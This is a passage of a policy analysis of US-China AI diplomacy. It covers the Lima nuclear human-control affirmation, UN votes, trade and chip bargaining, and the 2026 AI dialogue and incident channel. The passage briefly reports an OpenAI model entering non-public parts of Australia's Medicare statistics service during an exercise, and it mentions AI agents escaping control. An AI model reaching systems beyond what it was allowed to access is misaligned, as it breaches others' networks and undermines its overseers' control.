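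The Lima wording also leaves unclear what counts as human control over the decision. A leader could give orders in peacetime for a computer to launch missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions at home and the capital stopped responding. The leader would have made a decision, but perhaps years before the attack and without knowing anything about it. One government could call this human control, while the other could call it a violation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went part of the way towards such an arrangement, although by most accounts it still relied on officers in a bunker to launch.

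### Whether another country could check

Neither president offered the other a way to check compliance. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. Finding out whether a person or a program makes a decision is much harder. Satellites cannot photograph software, and a government could show inspectors one program and install another after they left. Showing them the real system would also be risky, because an enemy who understood it might learn how to deceive or disable it. RSIS notes that governments design these systems to be isolated and opaque, and that nuclear powers have consistently been reluctant to disclose details about them.

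Governments could offer each other partial evidence by publishing their rules on who must approve a launch or by inviting observers to exercises. These steps would show a government's stated intentions but not what its computers do. China has been wary of standard requirements for openness about nuclear weapons. In October 2025 its delegate told a UN committee that countries should take openness measures voluntarily and in line with their own conditions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He was objecting to a Japanese resolution on disarmament, but the argument would apply equally to inspections of command systems.

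Verification matters less for this promise than for most, because a government usually gains little by breaking it in secret. An automatic response deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and few leaders would want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. The main exception would be a government that expected an enemy to kill its leaders before they could respond. Such a government might secretly build an automatic system as insurance.

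### What each government did next

Biden had two months left in office, and Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurances from Trump's team about the agreement. The Trump administration nevertheless repeated the older American commitment on October 31, 2025, when France spoke at the UN on behalf of the United States, Britain and itself. The three governments did not mention Lima, but described human control as a "long-standing commitment" and used their wider formula, which covers informing and executing a decision.

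In April 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The annual defence policy law that Biden signed in December 2024, five weeks after Lima, contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not cut off any funding.

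In 2025, Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, raising the question of whether China and the United States would go beyond what they affirmed in Lima. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of their November 16, 2024 affirmation and urges other countries to make similar declarations. It also goes well beyond that affirmation. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including any that contain AI. It also urges nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies stating that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is not legally binding.

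The resolution passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On December 1, 2025, the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no country with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

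The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar but gives no details. India abstained even though its delegate said that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's delegate called the resolution premature, saying that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control. He said any commitments would therefore be "speculative" and open to different interpretations, a criticism that applies equally to the Lima sentence.

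There may have been other reasons too. RSIS suggests that Britain, France, Russia and the United States feared that even a non-binding text would create expectations about their behaviour. The Trump administration also opposed international rules on AI more generally. American diplomats said that a separate resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology.

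The United States and China have both accepted only the narrowest of these three texts:

| Text | What people should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
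| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Voted against | Abstained |

The wording alone explains China's vote better than the American one. China had accepted human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the United States already had a policy that covered much of the process surrounding that decision. The United States seems to have objected less to the principle than to letting the General Assembly set terms for it.

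On the same day, the United States voted against the resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5, and against one on autonomous weapons, which passed 164 to 6. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, but neither opposed nor abstained on the military AI resolution. In February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on military AI, in A Coruña. This time neither country joined the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Chinese delegate spoke at the summit about "human-centered military artificial intelligence".

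### A first red line or an easy promise

Sullivan defended the Lima agreement as a first step, telling reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and build up from basic principles. He did not think either country was about to let AI control its nuclear weapons. He worried more about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" about either technology. He hoped others could carry the work forward, but said he was not predicting further steps.

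His remarks also support the case against the agreement. If neither government intended to let a computer start a nuclear war, the presidents gave up nothing by ruling it out. The promise resembles the one Clinton and Jiang made in 1998 on nuclear targeting, which also required little of either country and led to no agreement. Biden and Xi named something to control, but they set no deadline and, unlike Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, gave negotiators no instructions.

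China presumably gave something up by making the promise, though, or it would have made it when Washington first asked. Its agreement after months of refusal shows that its position could move, at least on a narrow point and in a text it had helped to write. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent reported agreement on a broader principle about humans in military decisions, which is some evidence that the idea could be extended.

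Defenders can also argue that governments find it easiest to forbid a weapon before anyone has built it. In 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States told the United Nations that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons into orbit. Neither had such weapons there, so the statements required little change from either country. The General Assembly welcomed both statements that October and called on all countries to do the same. Four years later, the Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding.

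That precedent shows that an easy promise can become law, but in 1963 both superpowers supported the resolution that turned their statements into a general principle. When Mexico offered a resolution in 2025 that cited the US and Chinese affirmation at Lima, the United States voted against it and China abstained. The two countries could still write the narrower Lima principle into a bilateral agreement without accepting Mexico's wording. To do so, they would need to define human control and decide whether a leader's standing order to a computer would satisfy it.

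## Trump and Xi in 2025: AI as a matter of trade

In 2025 Trump and Xi spoke by phone four times and met once, in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Neither government reported that they had discussed the dangers of AI or renewed the Lima principle on nuclear weapons. When AI came up, it was mainly as a trade issue, because the two countries spent much of the year in a trade war in which American chips and Chinese metals were among the strongest sources of leverage.

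### Four calls and a meeting

The American account of a call is usually a short post by Trump on Truth Social, his social network. The Chinese government published several paragraphs about each call.

| Contact | AI in the American account | AI in the Chinese account | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17, call | No | No | Trade, fentanyl, TikTok, Taiwan, Ukraine |
| June 5, call | No | No | Rare earths, trade talks, Taiwan |
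| September 19, call | No | No | Trade, TikTok, fentanyl, Ukraine |
| October 30, Busan | As chips and investment | As a field for cooperation | Tariffs, rare earths, soybeans, fentanyl |
| November 24, call | No | No | Taiwan, Ukraine, soybeans, fentanyl |

Trump and Xi spoke by phone in January, when Trump was still president-elect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Xi and Trump Speak Via Phone* describes the call as probably their first direct contact since Trump left office in 2021. Trump wrote that they had discussed trade, fentanyl, the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and "many other subjects". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President-Elect Donald J. Trump* (2025), they also agreed to set up "a channel of strategic communication" on major issues. They could have used it to discuss AI, but the Chinese accounts of their later contacts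 that year do not mention the channel again.

There may have been more than four calls. Trump told Fox News that he had spoken to Xi since the inauguration. When asked to confirm this, the Chinese foreign ministry referred only to the January 17 call, according to The Standard's *Beijing declines to confirm Trump*.

In a June phone call with Trump, Xi said the two governments should communicate more on foreign affairs, trade, military matters and law enforcement, according to the International Department of the CPC Central Committee's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2025). He did not ask Trump to resume the government talks on AI that he had promised at Woodside nineteen months earlier. Trump's own account of the call covered rare earths, another round of trade talks and possible state visits, according to Feng's summary for the American broadcaster NPR,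 *Trump and Xi talk on the phone* (2025).

The September call was largely about TikTok, whose American business the two governments were trying to settle. Trump listed trade, fentanyl, the war in Ukraine and the approval of a TikTok deal as topics (Michigan Public, 2025). Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. can achieve mutual success, shared prosperity* (2025) added that Xi warned against "unilateral trade restrictions". The full Chinese text, translated in Wang's *Chinese readout of Xi-Trump phone call on Friday* (2025), does not mention AI either. In November Xi wanted to talk about Taiwan, according to *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Trump's post left Taiwan out and praised a deal for "our Great Farmers", according to Michigan Public's *Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping hold a call and discuss trade* (2025).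 The two versions, printed together in Geopolitechs' *Xi and Trump discussed Taiwan, 'fascism and militarism,' and the Russia–Ukraine conflict*, share little beyond Ukraine.

The presidents may have discussed AI on these calls without either side saying so. Trump's lists of topics were loose, and the one in November ended with "etc." But the Chinese accounts mentioned exchange students and the families of American airmen who fought in China during the Second World War, so Beijing could easily have added a sentence about AI if it had wanted to show that the presidents were working on it.

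### AI in the accounts of Busan

At Busan, Xi saw "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and wanted the responsible departments to talk more, according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) gives the same list. Xi may have been thinking of AI's dangers, since every other item is a problem that governments try to suppress. But the ministry did not say so, and Beijing had also presented AI as a field for cooperation after Woodside.

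The ministry attributed this list to Xi alone. It said both presidents had agreed to cooperate in "economic, trade, energy and other fields" but did not mention AI there. Xi had made an offer, but his own government did not claim that Trump had accepted it.

The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), does not mention AI. Trump brought it up once with reporters on the flight home, saying that Xi had congratulated him on the money coming into the United States for car plants and AI. He also said there were things he and Xi could have discussed but didn't, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025).

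The reporters also asked Trump about nuclear weapons, because just before the meeting he had written about resuming nuclear tests. He said that he would like to see "de-nuclearization", that his government was discussing it with Russia, and that China would be added if those talks made progress. He did not mention human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Xi and Biden had affirmed in Lima less than a year earlier. Human control was still American policy, but Trump had not made it a topic of his talks with Xi.

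### Tariffs, rare earths and the one-year truce

When Trump returned to office, the two countries' tariffs on each other's goods averaged about 20 percent. He added 10 percentage points in February and kept raising the American rate until it reached 145 percent in April, as Feng recounts. China retaliated with tariffs and restricted exports of some of the metals American and European manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. In May negotiators meeting in Geneva agreed to suspend most of the new tariffs for 90 days, which brought the American rate down to 30 percent and China's to 10 percent. Within weeks each government accused the other of breaking the deal, and the presidents spent much of their June call on how to save it.

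On October 9, China announced much broader controls on rare earths, intended to apply worldwide. The United States had extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Each government could now cut off supplies that the other's technology companies could not quickly replace.

In Busan the presidents agreed to suspend most of these measures. According to the White House, China would put off the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and drop its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would suspend the rule on affiliates for a year from November 10, 2025, and cut its tariffs by ten percentage points. Trump told reporters on his plane that the deal was for one year and that he expected the two sides to extend it routinely.

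Much of this truce concerned the materials and companies on which AI depends, although the White House never used the term "AI". The American list of Chinese promises, which included purchases of at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year until 2028, was far more exact than anything the two governments had said about AI. Trade officials had bargained for months and had quantities and dates ready for the presidents to approve, but no officials had done the same for AI because the talks that began in Geneva in 2024 had lapsed after one meeting.

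### Nvidia's chips

Trump also treated the chips that run AI as goods to bargain over. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, one of its weaker chips for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision in July. That summer Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China, according to Torre News' *Trump greenlights Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2025).

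The day before he met Xi, Trump called Nvidia's most advanced chip line, Blackwell, "super-duper" and said he might bring it up at the meeting. Hunnicutt and Baptista, reporting for Reuters, thought the remark had probably helped make Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about chips but not about Blackwell. He said China would discuss purchases with Nvidia directly, and the US government would act as "the arbitrator or the referee". Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from using the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington had approved, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025).

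On December 8 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 though a generation behind Blackwell. The US government would take a 25 percent cut, and only "approved customers" could buy. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that Trump had told Xi about the decision. DW quoted Trump's post, which said "President Xi responded positively!" It called the decision a marked departure from the policy of Biden, who had restricted such chips for fear that China's military would use them.

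Xi's officials were less positive. A day later, Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that regulators in Beijing were considering only limited access to the H200. According to several contributors to DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Beijing was still holding up the sales the following May. One of them, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, explained that China's AI companies wanted the computing power but its security officials did not want the country to depend on American chips.

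In December 2025 Trump gave China some of the relief from chip controls that Biden had refused to trade for promises on AI safety, and took a share of the revenue in return. His announced conditions concerned the customers and American national security, and included no Chinese commitment on AI safety. He may have passed up a chance to obtain one, but Beijing's hesitation suggests that China would not have offered much for the H200. It might have offered more for Blackwell.

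### Trump at the United Nations

Trump spoke about the dangers of AI in 2025, but not to Xi. On September 23, four days after their call, he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He then said AI could be "one of the great things ever, but it also can be dangerous".

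The proposal was a surprise because the United States had resisted a verification system for the convention since rejecting the draft protocol in 2001. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, called it "a meaningful rhetorical shift". Russia, which had often obstructed work on the convention, called the idea brilliant. Fluegel was less impressed by the technology. Equipment that makes medicines can also make weapons, so an inspector may be unable to tell a legitimate laboratory from a covert programme, and none of the experts he describes thought that AI could solve this by itself. He still wanted diplomats to use Trump's interest, but warned in December that it was already fading because there had been no follow-up.

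*A very thin gruel, indeed*, published on The Trench by someone who has attended meetings on the convention for 29 years, doubts that there was a plan. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House and the State Department published nothing to explain it. According to rumour in Geneva, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. When the convention's members met in Geneva in December, the United States did not submit a working paper. Instead, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, spoke at a lunchtime event outside the formal meeting. He suggested using AI to help governments fill in their reports, flag suspicious research and screen orders for DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The formal meeting ended after one day because Russia had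 blocked the agenda.

Trump proposed using AI to enforce a treaty about something else, so the proposal would not have limited AI even if his officials had pursued it. His diplomats made a similar argument to a UN committee on October 27, three days before Busan, in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). They said that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements" and that efforts to control AI itself through the UN were "counterproductive".

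The administration had already made that second point in September. The day after Trump's speech, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* explains that the administration sees such governance as an obstacle to innovation. In their October statement, the Americans objected to "centralized control" by international bodies but said they were ready to work with other countries to encourage innovation. A bilateral agreement with China would not have contradicted that position, although encouraging innovation is very different from agreeing on limits.

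### Xi's proposal for a world AI organization

Two days after Busan, at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, the kind of body that Kratsios had rejected. Beijing had proposed it earlier in the year, but Aletihad's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025), a Reuters report, described these as Xi's first comments on the plan. He said the organization could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials had suggested basing it in Shanghai.

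Xi said little about risk. *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) mentions safety once, in a call for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The rest of the passage is about sharing technology, teaching people to use AI and helping countries that have fallen behind. China took the same approach in its 2024 UN resolution.

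Trump had flown home straight after meeting Xi, so he was not there to respond. APEC's 21 members, including the United States and China, approved a document on AI in Gyeongju. But APEC is a consultative forum, so the document created no obligations, and the two presidents had not negotiated it with each other.

### Two explanations for the silence on risk

The presidents may have been silent because interest in AI risk had gone, at least in Washington. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, his officials were campaigning against international rules, and he asked for money when he had chips to offer. Or the two governments may have needed a working relationship before they could take up a subject this delicate. The sociologist Junmin Wang, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought relations in the spring of 2025 were at their worst in about half a century. With a 30 percent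 tariff to argue about in a ninety-minute phone call, the presidents may reasonably have left AI for later.

The second explanation fits Beijing better than Washington. Xi listed AI as a subject for joint work at the meeting that produced the truce. Trump's government showed no sign of taking up the offer in the following weeks, so a lack of interest explains American behavior in 2025 at least as well.

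In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would talk about AI, and in September they added the incident channel. The silence of 2025 therefore did not mean that such talks were over. The truce came before the AI talks, which suggests that the relationship had to recover first.

But that cannot be the whole explanation. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside in 2023, they both restored military contacts and promised AI talks, without waiting to see whether relations would improve. And trade was far from settled in May 2026. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, told DigiChina that the main purpose of the Beijing summit had been to reaffirm the Busan truce, and that this did not seem to have happened. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said only "We'll see about that" when asked about extending the truce.

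Shortly before the Beijing summit, the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, an AI model with powerful hacking abilities. Lee thought the release was at least part of the reason for the sudden interest in AI safety, because it moved the discussion from general principles to the weaknesses of particular networks. Triolo saw the same concern in both capitals. The Busan truce probably made it easier for the presidents to talk, but it had been in force for six months before they agreed to.

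According to Lee, Chinese officials first suspected that Mythos was American hype or an excuse to deny China access to it. They then worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. That gave Beijing a practical reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, whether or not it trusted Washington.

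## Beijing and Washington, 2026: a government dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents

In 2026 Trump and Xi revived the government talks on AI that Biden's officials had held only once. In Beijing in May, they agreed that the two governments would discuss AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced the dialogue's name and the month of its next meeting, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Neither president accepted a limit on the AI that his country may build or use.

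### What brought AI risk back to the summits

Contributors to the DigiChina forum argued that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shortly before the Beijing summit did much to revive the subject. Banks' fears about such models alarmed the Treasury. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money. By mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their systems, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected similar leaps in models from Google and OpenAI. His work with the banks helps explain why a finance minister came to lead the AI talks with China.

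Chinese officials worried about their own networks, but Lizzi Lee told DigiChina that Beijing also saw AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead. Lee expected Beijing to write rules for agents while speeding up their use.

Bessent later gave a different account of Chinese motives. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". Anyone can use and adapt such models, and Bessent complained that they came "without guardrails". He said it helped change minds in Beijing when Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

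Describing the danger as a Chinese product suited Bessent, but Chinese ministries have since given his description some support. They proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and justified them partly by the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

AI systems had also begun to enter other organizations' computers without anyone ordering an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but if the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry,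 officials there might well take it for espionage.

In May Bessent talked mainly about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. By September, according to Brown, Bessent's talks with Chinese officials also covered uncontrolled AI agents. That change suggests that accidents over the summer, as well as Mythos, influenced the agenda, although Bessent's example was Kimi.

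### Beijing, May 14 and 15

Trump and Xi issued no joint statement in Beijing. The phrase most often associated with their meeting was "constructive strategic stability". Junmin Wang told DigiChina that it built on "strategic stability", a term the US government had adopted in February. In arms control, strategic stability usually means a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. The presidents used the phrase much more loosely, to describe relations between the two countries in general, and it committed neither of them to anything on AI.

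Bessent gave most of the detail on AI. On the first day of the summit he told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". He said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models (quoted in Awesome Capital, *Bessent*, 2026). He seems to have meant an agreed procedure, although a protocol can also be a binding treaty, like the Montreal Protocol.

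He also described the plan in terms that Beijing was unlikely to accept. The United States would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", The Daily Signal reported. Bessent said the discussions were possible only because the United States was ahead in AI. That may have reassured Americans who disliked the idea of talks, but the lead does little to explain why the discussions were possible, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when the talks lapsed after one meeting.

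Paul Triolo told DigiChina that Washington should go further than a protocol and consider helping China use advanced models to defend its critical infrastructure. He argued that a major power left outside any shared defence would remain a weak point for everyone.

At the summit, the presidents agreed to set up two bodies for economic disputes, a Board of Trade to discuss tariff cuts and a Board of Investment. Junmin Wang considered them a less eye-catching but profound achievement, because regular negotiation might stop either government from suddenly wrecking the truce. AI had no such body in May, and when officials finally discussed it in September, they did so at a meeting about trade.

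### The first AI talks, held inside the trade consultations

On September 20, Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade with the United States, met Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. After the New York talks, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in the Associated Press report *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

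Chinese officials were much less forthcoming. Xinhua's report ended with one sentence on the subject: the two sides "also held dialogues on AI-related issues" (carried in People's Daily, *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the American proposal. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was already calling the mechanism an "initial outcome" of the talks that other countries might copy.

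Four days later He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but outside the trade consultations.

Stanciuc reported that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI discussion. The Americans had taken the same position before the Geneva talks, which left Chinese officials with little to gain from them. In New York, however, trade was the main business, so China could complain about American restrictions in one part of the meeting and discuss AI safety in another.

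### Xi's state visit, September 23 to 25

On September 24, the day they met at the White House, Trump and Xi publicly took opposite positions on AI. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) interpreted this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". According to the article, the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

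Xi committed himself to little, since he did not explain what control would require or who would check it. Trump was reluctant because, he argued, slowing down would help China catch up. He softened a little in November, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" but rejecting any that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*.

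That objection applies to rules that would bind only Americans. A limit on both countries would not leave the United States behind if each could be sure the other was complying. It might preserve the American lead, although it could also give China time to catch up. Trump's stated reasons therefore don't rule out a treaty, but they would make him insist on verification, which neither president mentioned.

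The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The presidents extended their trade truce by two months. Their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and the governments published two short passages on AI.

### The American and Chinese texts

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25. China published its own list of results the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the two documents' passages on AI, with the American wording as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

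| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
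| Incident channel | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated them together. After Woodside, the two governments had disagreed about the purpose of their AI talks, but in September 2026 they described it in almost the same words. This makes the dialogue and the channel firmer commitments than anything Bessent had announced alone, even though they did not issue the passages as a joint statement.

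The most visible difference is the name. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. The Chinese government used "AI" throughout its text. Chinese officials may have agreed only that the Americans could use their own name for the dialogue.

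The disagreement over what "superintelligence" means would matter more in a treaty. Researchers usually reserve the word for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, while the White House uses it for AI in general. If negotiators put the word into binding rules without defining it, a government could argue that its existing models were not powerful enough to be covered.

The dates also differ slightly, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the New York session as the first. Neither specified who would attend, how long the dialogue would last or whether they would meet again after November.

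AI comes seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. The order may mean little, but the wording is a better sign of how AI ranked beside trade. "The two heads of state" endorse what their negotiators have agreed on trade and "give instructions" for officials to carry it out, whereas "the two sides" agree to exchange views on AI and nobody receives instructions. In Geneva in 1985, by contrast, Reagan and Gorbachev told their negotiators to speed up talks on particular weapons.

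The governments kept the proposals that required the least of them. Neither passage on AI includes Xi's call for human control or the protocol on best practices that Bessent had described in May.

Within days, the two governments described the dialogue differently. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). As in 2025, Kratsios objected to international bodies, which would not rule out a bilateral treaty, but given his worry about where the talks might lead, he was presumably not preparing to negotiate one.

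### How the incident channel would work

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. It is unclear how far the two governments have got in building it. A week after they announced their agreement, Brown reported that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thinks Beijing will agree. Bessent may have meant the detailed procedures, or he may have given the interview before the summit. On November 6, Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng by video. China's account of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI.

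Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue and the channel in a speech on November 10 to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes, and that the countries were setting up a way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

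These were American expectations. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not list testing before release or human judgment among the dialogue's subjects. Bessent's idea of a best-practice protocol had also become more modest: in May he had spoken of spreading American practices around the world, but by November he expected an exchange.

The public statements leave most of the channel's workings undecided:

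| Question | What officials have said | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | In September, an incident that could affect national security; in November, a "serious" incident involving a country's own models | How serious it must be, and who decides |
| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing beyond "either government" | Which offices send and receive warnings |
| What must a warning contain? | Nothing | Whether the sender must name the model, the company or the systems affected |
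| What must follow? | Nothing | Whether the receiver must reply, investigate or hold back from retaliating |

The two descriptions of the trigger would cover different events. A criminal gang that used AI to shut down a port would threaten national security, even if neither government's models were at fault. A model that escaped from a company's test and did no damage might be a serious incident without threatening anyone's security. Under a vague rule, each government could decide for itself that an embarrassing case fell below the threshold.

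A government can also report only the incidents it knows about. Private companies develop the leading American models, and Bessent told Brown that the government's reviews of them were voluntary, though it reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns. If a company discovered that its model had entered a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing only after hearing from the company. If someone in a third country downloaded a Chinese open model, altered it and lost control of it, Beijing might not know about the incident and might not regard the model as its own.

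Even a prompt warning could leave the receiver unsure how to interpret it. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche pointed out that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. An assurance that the incident was an accident would help if the receiver believed it. But a government that had ordered an intrusion could give the same assurance, so the receiver would want evidence, such as records of what the model had done. Those records might reveal how the model worked or which weaknesses it had found.

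Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two countries start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder them. Such exchanges might also help officials practice judging each other's reports before an emergency, since an untested channel is most likely to fail when both governments are already suspicious.

The two militaries have promised their own memorandum on crisis communication. The September texts do not specify whether officers would use the military arrangements, the AI channel or both if an AI incident affected armed forces.

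### Whether the November session took place

On November 17, a day before the APEC leaders' meeting opened in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the next exchange. It remains unclear whether officials held a session that month.

The vague September wording would make it easy to claim success. Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Neither text required a separate meeting of officials or specified who should take part, so either government could count any conversation about AI between the presidents as the promised exchange. That would barely keep the promise, because officials need time together to agree on what counts as an incident, and presidents are unlikely to do that at a summit.

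### What changed after 2024

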